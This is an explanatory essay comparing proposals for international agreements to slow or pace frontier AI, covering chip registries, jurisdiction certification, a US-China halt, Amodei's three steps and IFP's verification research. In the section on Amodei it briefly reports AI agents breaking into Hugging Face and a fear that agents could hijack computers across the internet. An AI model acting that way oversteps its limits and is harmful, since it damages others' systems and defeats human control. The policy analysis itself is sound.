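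A registry would give each advanced chip a unique identity number, and auditors would check that chips were where their owners said. Belfield also cites a way to catch secret training runs, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not return a solution in time, it may be in use for an unreported run. The auditor never sees what the chip is computing, so a government worried about secrets might accept this more readily than on-site inspections.

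China could get chips under this plan by passing the same test as everyone else, whereas current export controls state no such condition. The joint project is harder to reconcile with that offer, because Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase, after the allies have built up the project and absorbed its remaining competitors. China would see the world's largest AI project growing without it, and might start a rival project long before anyone invited it to talks.

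Belfield expected the agency to grow out of the network of safety institutes and the AI summits. Both now emphasize safety less, which makes that outcome less likely. The plan also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge concentrations of chips. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the plan much less attractive.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a related design in 2023. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or models, for meeting international standards on civilian AI. Members could ban imports from uncertified countries if AI was used anywhere in the goods' supply chains, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised hardware. Certification could require a country to apply both restrictions, so each new member would make staying out more expensive.

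The approach comes partly from aviation, where a UN agency audits national regulators and a country can turn away airlines whose home regulator falls short. China might accept this more easily than other inspections, because foreigners would examine its regulator rather than its companies' model weights. But a regulator could pass the audit and still ignore a dangerous project that its own government wanted. The system would not cover military AI.

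The import ban may also be too severe to be a credible threat. As more companies use AI in design and manufacturing, the ban would come close to covering all Chinese goods if China were uncertified. Nordhaus's climate clubs relied on small tariffs that members were willing to charge. Few governments would give up most of their trade with China over a failed audit, and the Chinese government would know that. A small tariff, or a ban on AI services alone, would be more credible.

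### Starting with Washington and Beijing

Belfield leaves agreements with rivals until the end, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with one. In it, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California propose that the United States and China lead a halt to work on AI that far exceeds human ability until developers can build it safely. They think this could take decades.

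The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. GPT-4, a model from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figure, or 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on GPT-4's scale.

Members would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and small companies. By comparison, the American chip rule of November 2026 applies to Chinese customers only above about 750 H100s.

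Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips by following supply chains, watching electricity use, questioning whistleblowers and demanding inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at first, and security features on the chips might later replace some visits. The United States and China could each run their own checks, so neither would have to rely on a neutral body it did not trust.

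Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could eventually allow a permitted training run to produce a forbidden ability. This is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher with a new idea may need only a laptop, while a large data centre uses enough electricity to be detectable by satellite or by a power company.

They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The coalition would therefore have to bring in other countries by promising security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions on those that refused.

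The agreement would give China a founding seat on its executive council and end the American lead. No other design offers China as much, which also makes this one the hardest to get Washington to accept. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead, and that the agreement would risk leaking secrets to inspectors, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will does not exist yet, and they describe stages by which governments could move toward the full agreement.

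### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems.

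Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Most signatories would accept very fast progress by historical standards, as long as people could keep up with it.

The letter does not set out a plan. IFP points out that the letter contains no specific justification for its claims and that many different policies could satisfy its request. People who agree on almost nothing else could therefore sign it. The letter does show that many of the people building these models want their government to work with other countries, which is awkward for an administration that says it is protecting American companies from global rules.

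### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei defined "pacing" more precisely. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January 2026 Amodei thought it essentially impossible to slow AI down because dictatorships would carry on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could hijack computers across the whole internet.

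He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work in its offices and check how it trains and protects its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, with legal help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

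The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and much the same access as the company's own risk teams, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Aditya Sinha, an Indian policy specialist, objects in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* that bank supervisors work for the government, whereas these evaluators would have a contract with the company they were checking. China would have even more reason to object if the US offered the evaluators' reports as proof that American companies were complying with a treaty.

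For the global step, Amodei describes four increasingly ambitious deals with China. The first is a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons. Governments could then require tests of powerful models before release, agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself, and perhaps one day pause altogether. He considers a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he would keep chips and chipmaking machines from China throughout, and wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". The Indian Express says he expects that widening the lead over three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits later. But if, as he warns, the worst agents could arrive within a year, an agreement that waits for a longer lead may come too late. The ban on help with biological weapons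 and the first two steps would not have to wait.

### A race that chip controls may not end

Sinha criticises the plan using a model of a two-country AI race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four possible outcomes: both countries prefer to pause, both race, both want to pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. Sinha thinks Amodei is worried about the last outcome and hopes to prevent it by cutting off the follower's chips. But in the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it loses chips.

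An example with invented numbers helps show why. Suppose Beijing thinks a sprint would be worth 20, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 10, which is less than 20, so it sprints. Chip controls that cut the sprint's value to 15 would not change its decision. If it came to see a catastrophe as a loss of 300, the expected loss would be 30, and it would not sprint even without chip controls.

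Chip controls could work in this example if they cut the value of the sprint below 10. They could also gain time without changing Beijing's mind. But the example suggests that giving Chinese officials evidence about dangerous AI behaviour could be as useful as restricting their access to chips. By Sinha's count, Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing.

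Sinha also questions the speed limit, which Amodei models on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. Countries could count missiles by satellite, but they cannot tell that way what a data centre is computing. The nuclear test ban of 1963 may be a better precedent, because it banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, and left out underground tests, which they often could not detect.

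### Reactions in Beijing and Washington

According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded angrily to the essay, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while the United States was restricting China's access to computing power.

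Some Chinese researchers were angry too. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote that the most advanced AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports overwhelmingly supportive comments from Chinese technology workers. Liu also said he had joined the "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same models without him. Many American developers justify their work the same way, so engineers in both countries might support an agreement that changed what each side expected of the other.

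The official anger did not prevent a limited deal. Eleven days after Guo's remarks, the White House announced that Beijing had accepted the channel for AI incidents. This channel is comparable to the less ambitious deals on Amodei's list. China's security minister, Chen Yixin, had warned that "certain nations" could now use AI to find software flaws on a large scale. He clearly meant American models, and that fear gives Beijing some reason to want them tested.

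President Trump rejected the essay as well. KPBS reports that he called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Amodei's plan needs the US government's help from the second step onwards, so this was at least as serious an obstacle as Beijing's reaction. The newsletter article *America First* discusses the possibility that the United States could control the pace of AI alone because no other country can produce a frontier model. This would avoid negotiations, but the measured US lead of a few months leaves little time for a unilateral slowdown.

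### The November sequel

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) focuses mainly on American law. On November 30, he proposed five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way of pacing AI overall. Under the speed limit, a company could have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company also postponed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks.

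A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would be nearly as long as the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December. Companies could still sell the new model while they waited, so the wait would do less harm than this comparison suggests. But if AI comes to do most AI research, the delay would matter more with each generation of models, and American companies would press for China to have the same rule.

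Amodei had suggested pacing AI overall by either limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable or blocking models whose abilities outrun their safeguards. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), he now prefers blocking because it rewards companies for making models safer. Blocking is sensible for a national regulator, which can order a company to hand over a model for testing. It could be a step backwards for a treaty, because a foreign government can estimate how many chips a country has but cannot test a model it has never seen.

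Amodei welcomed the incident channel and again called for talks with China alongside tighter export controls, including an end to Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, names the three bills he supports: the MATCH Act, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

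Some members of Congress want to go further. Greg Casar has a bill with Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that they gave governments no role in enforcing those limits. An agreement among American companies could not bind Chinese ones, so Altman and Brockman's proposal would need government backing before it could become part of a treaty.

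### A longer lead and better checks

IFP argues that governments should prepare for pacing but not necessarily do it. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research were too dangerous, and a company doing that research would move people and computing power to safety work or useful applications. IFP makes 23 recommendations, chosen partly because most would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small.

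Seven of IFP's recommendations would extend the American lead through measures such as tighter chip controls, better protection of model weights and more electricity for data centres. IFP also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid progress, and to prepare ways of checking compliance. The lead is supposed to give Washington the time and leverage to do both.

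The recommendations on verification are the most original part. IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of it, and that none of the methods is mature. It describes four:

- meters in a data centre could record limited information, such as power use, to show what kind of work the chips are doing;
- secure features inside chips could confirm certain facts about how their owners use them;
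- a checker could run a small sample of a data centre's work again and compare the results;
- an AI inspector could examine secret files, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

Without better methods, governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. IFP worries that "pacing" would then be a euphemism for pausing.

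IFP proposes a contest to find weaknesses early. Each team would receive a small cluster of chips and make mock agreements with the others. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. If Chinese teams took part, they could try to break the equipment before their government had to depend on it. IFP does not list them among the likely competitors, but its categories are broad enough to include them.

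IFP cites as a precedent Project Vela, an American research programme for detecting nuclear tests that began in 1959, four years before the 1963 test ban. Better detection can allow a treaty to cover more, so funding AI verification now might determine whether a later agreement could limit AI self-improvement.

The plan's weak point is how it would look to the Chinese government. IFP also recommends that American intelligence agencies step up spying on Chinese regulators and AI companies. This would help to find data centres that China had not declared, and no agreement would be safe without some way of doing so. But Chinese officials would be preparing joint inspections with a government that was spying on them and trying to widen its lead in AI.

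### Starting without Washington

Other countries could begin some of this work themselves, building on Finland and Norway's September 2026 appeal. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes cooperate on guidelines for automated AI research and on the skills needed for verification. Britain and Singapore have already led joint tests in the existing network, so they would not need to wait for an American plan.

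Verification research suits middle powers because it is cheap compared with building frontier AI. IFP estimates that a good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. A government that hired 50 specialists would roughly double the size of the field. Washington and Beijing might also accept verification equipment from Singapore or Norway more readily than from each other, although both would still want to take it apart and inspect it first.

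Middle powers would have their own interests to protect. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, raises the concern that other countries will lose influence if the United States and China set the pace of AI between them. Sinha adds that any measure that slows China would also slow India, which Sinha ranks third in AI. If India helped write the rules, it could ask for an exemption for less powerful models or guaranteed access to computing power.

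The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have stronger leverage than diplomacy because they could, in principle, refuse to supply chipmaking machines, materials and memory to any country that built frontier AI without agreed tests, including the United States. Doing so would be very aggressive toward an ally that helps to defend them, and the United States also makes essential parts of the supply chain. Middle powers are more likely to produce a tested method and a draft text than a limit that either great power has to obey.

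### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who moves first | What draws others in | How members check | What China could gain | Where it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Countries with their own AI rules, then US allies | Access to advanced chips | Chip registry, audits, an international agency | Chips, if the agency certifies its rules | China builds a rival to the allied project |
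| Trager and colleagues | Countries willing to limit trade | Access to markets and hardware | Audits of national regulators | Trade and hardware, if certified | Members will not enforce an import ban on China |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | Security, AI infrastructure, threat of sanctions | Chip tracking, inspectors on site, intelligence | Equal leadership, an end to the US lead | Neither government is frightened enough to agree |
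| Amodei | One company, then democracies | Shared safety, pressure from a larger US lead | Evaluators inside companies | American restraint, but no advanced chips | China refuses, or the danger comes before the lead grows |
| IFP | United States | Joint guidelines, reliable verification | New technology, plus intelligence | A part in writing guidelines | China does not trust the tools or the motive |
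| Middle powers | Countries with AI institutes | Influence over the rules | Methods they develop together | Checks that are not American | Neither great power adopts the results |

### Verification in each design

Scher and colleagues' proposal depends most on verification, because each side would be relying on it when giving up the whole contest. Belfield's proposal requires less verification at first, since a government that wants chips can start by showing that it has a working regulator. Trager and colleagues' proposal requires the least technology but the most trust in other governments' officials.

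The designs that count chips or training operations also weaken over time, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models within any fixed limit every year. To counter this, Scher and colleagues would restrict research and let members change the limits. Belfield and Trager would have to keep adding smaller clusters and older chips to their rules, and each addition would affect more companies and raise more objections.

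Shared testing methods, incident warnings and a ban on AI help for biological weapons are much less exposed to this problem. Neither government gains much by cheating on them, so both could accept imperfect checks. These measures would not slow AI development, but after exchanging test results for a year, officials would know more about what they could verify next.

### A believable offer to China

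Belfield and Trager propose offering China access in return for compliance, but the United States would have to honour the offer. Congress is moving in the opposite direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to put stricter chip controls into the annual defence bill. If a future president promised to lift the controls once China passed an audit, Beijing would want that condition in the law itself.

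Even then, American officials would have good reason to object that China could pass a test of its civilian AI rules and still use some of the chips to build weapons. Selling chips only for use in monitored data centres would reduce this risk, but the monitoring would have to work before any sales began, so the offer of chips also depends on verification.

Amodei and IFP avoid this risk by offering no advanced chips. China would instead get a more careful, and perhaps slower, American industry. That could matter a good deal to the Chinese government if it fears a runaway American model, but very little if it mainly fears falling further behind. Washington could find out which by making part of its own restraint conditional on China's. For example, American law might require companies to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, and extend the wait to 90 days if China adopted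 the same rule.
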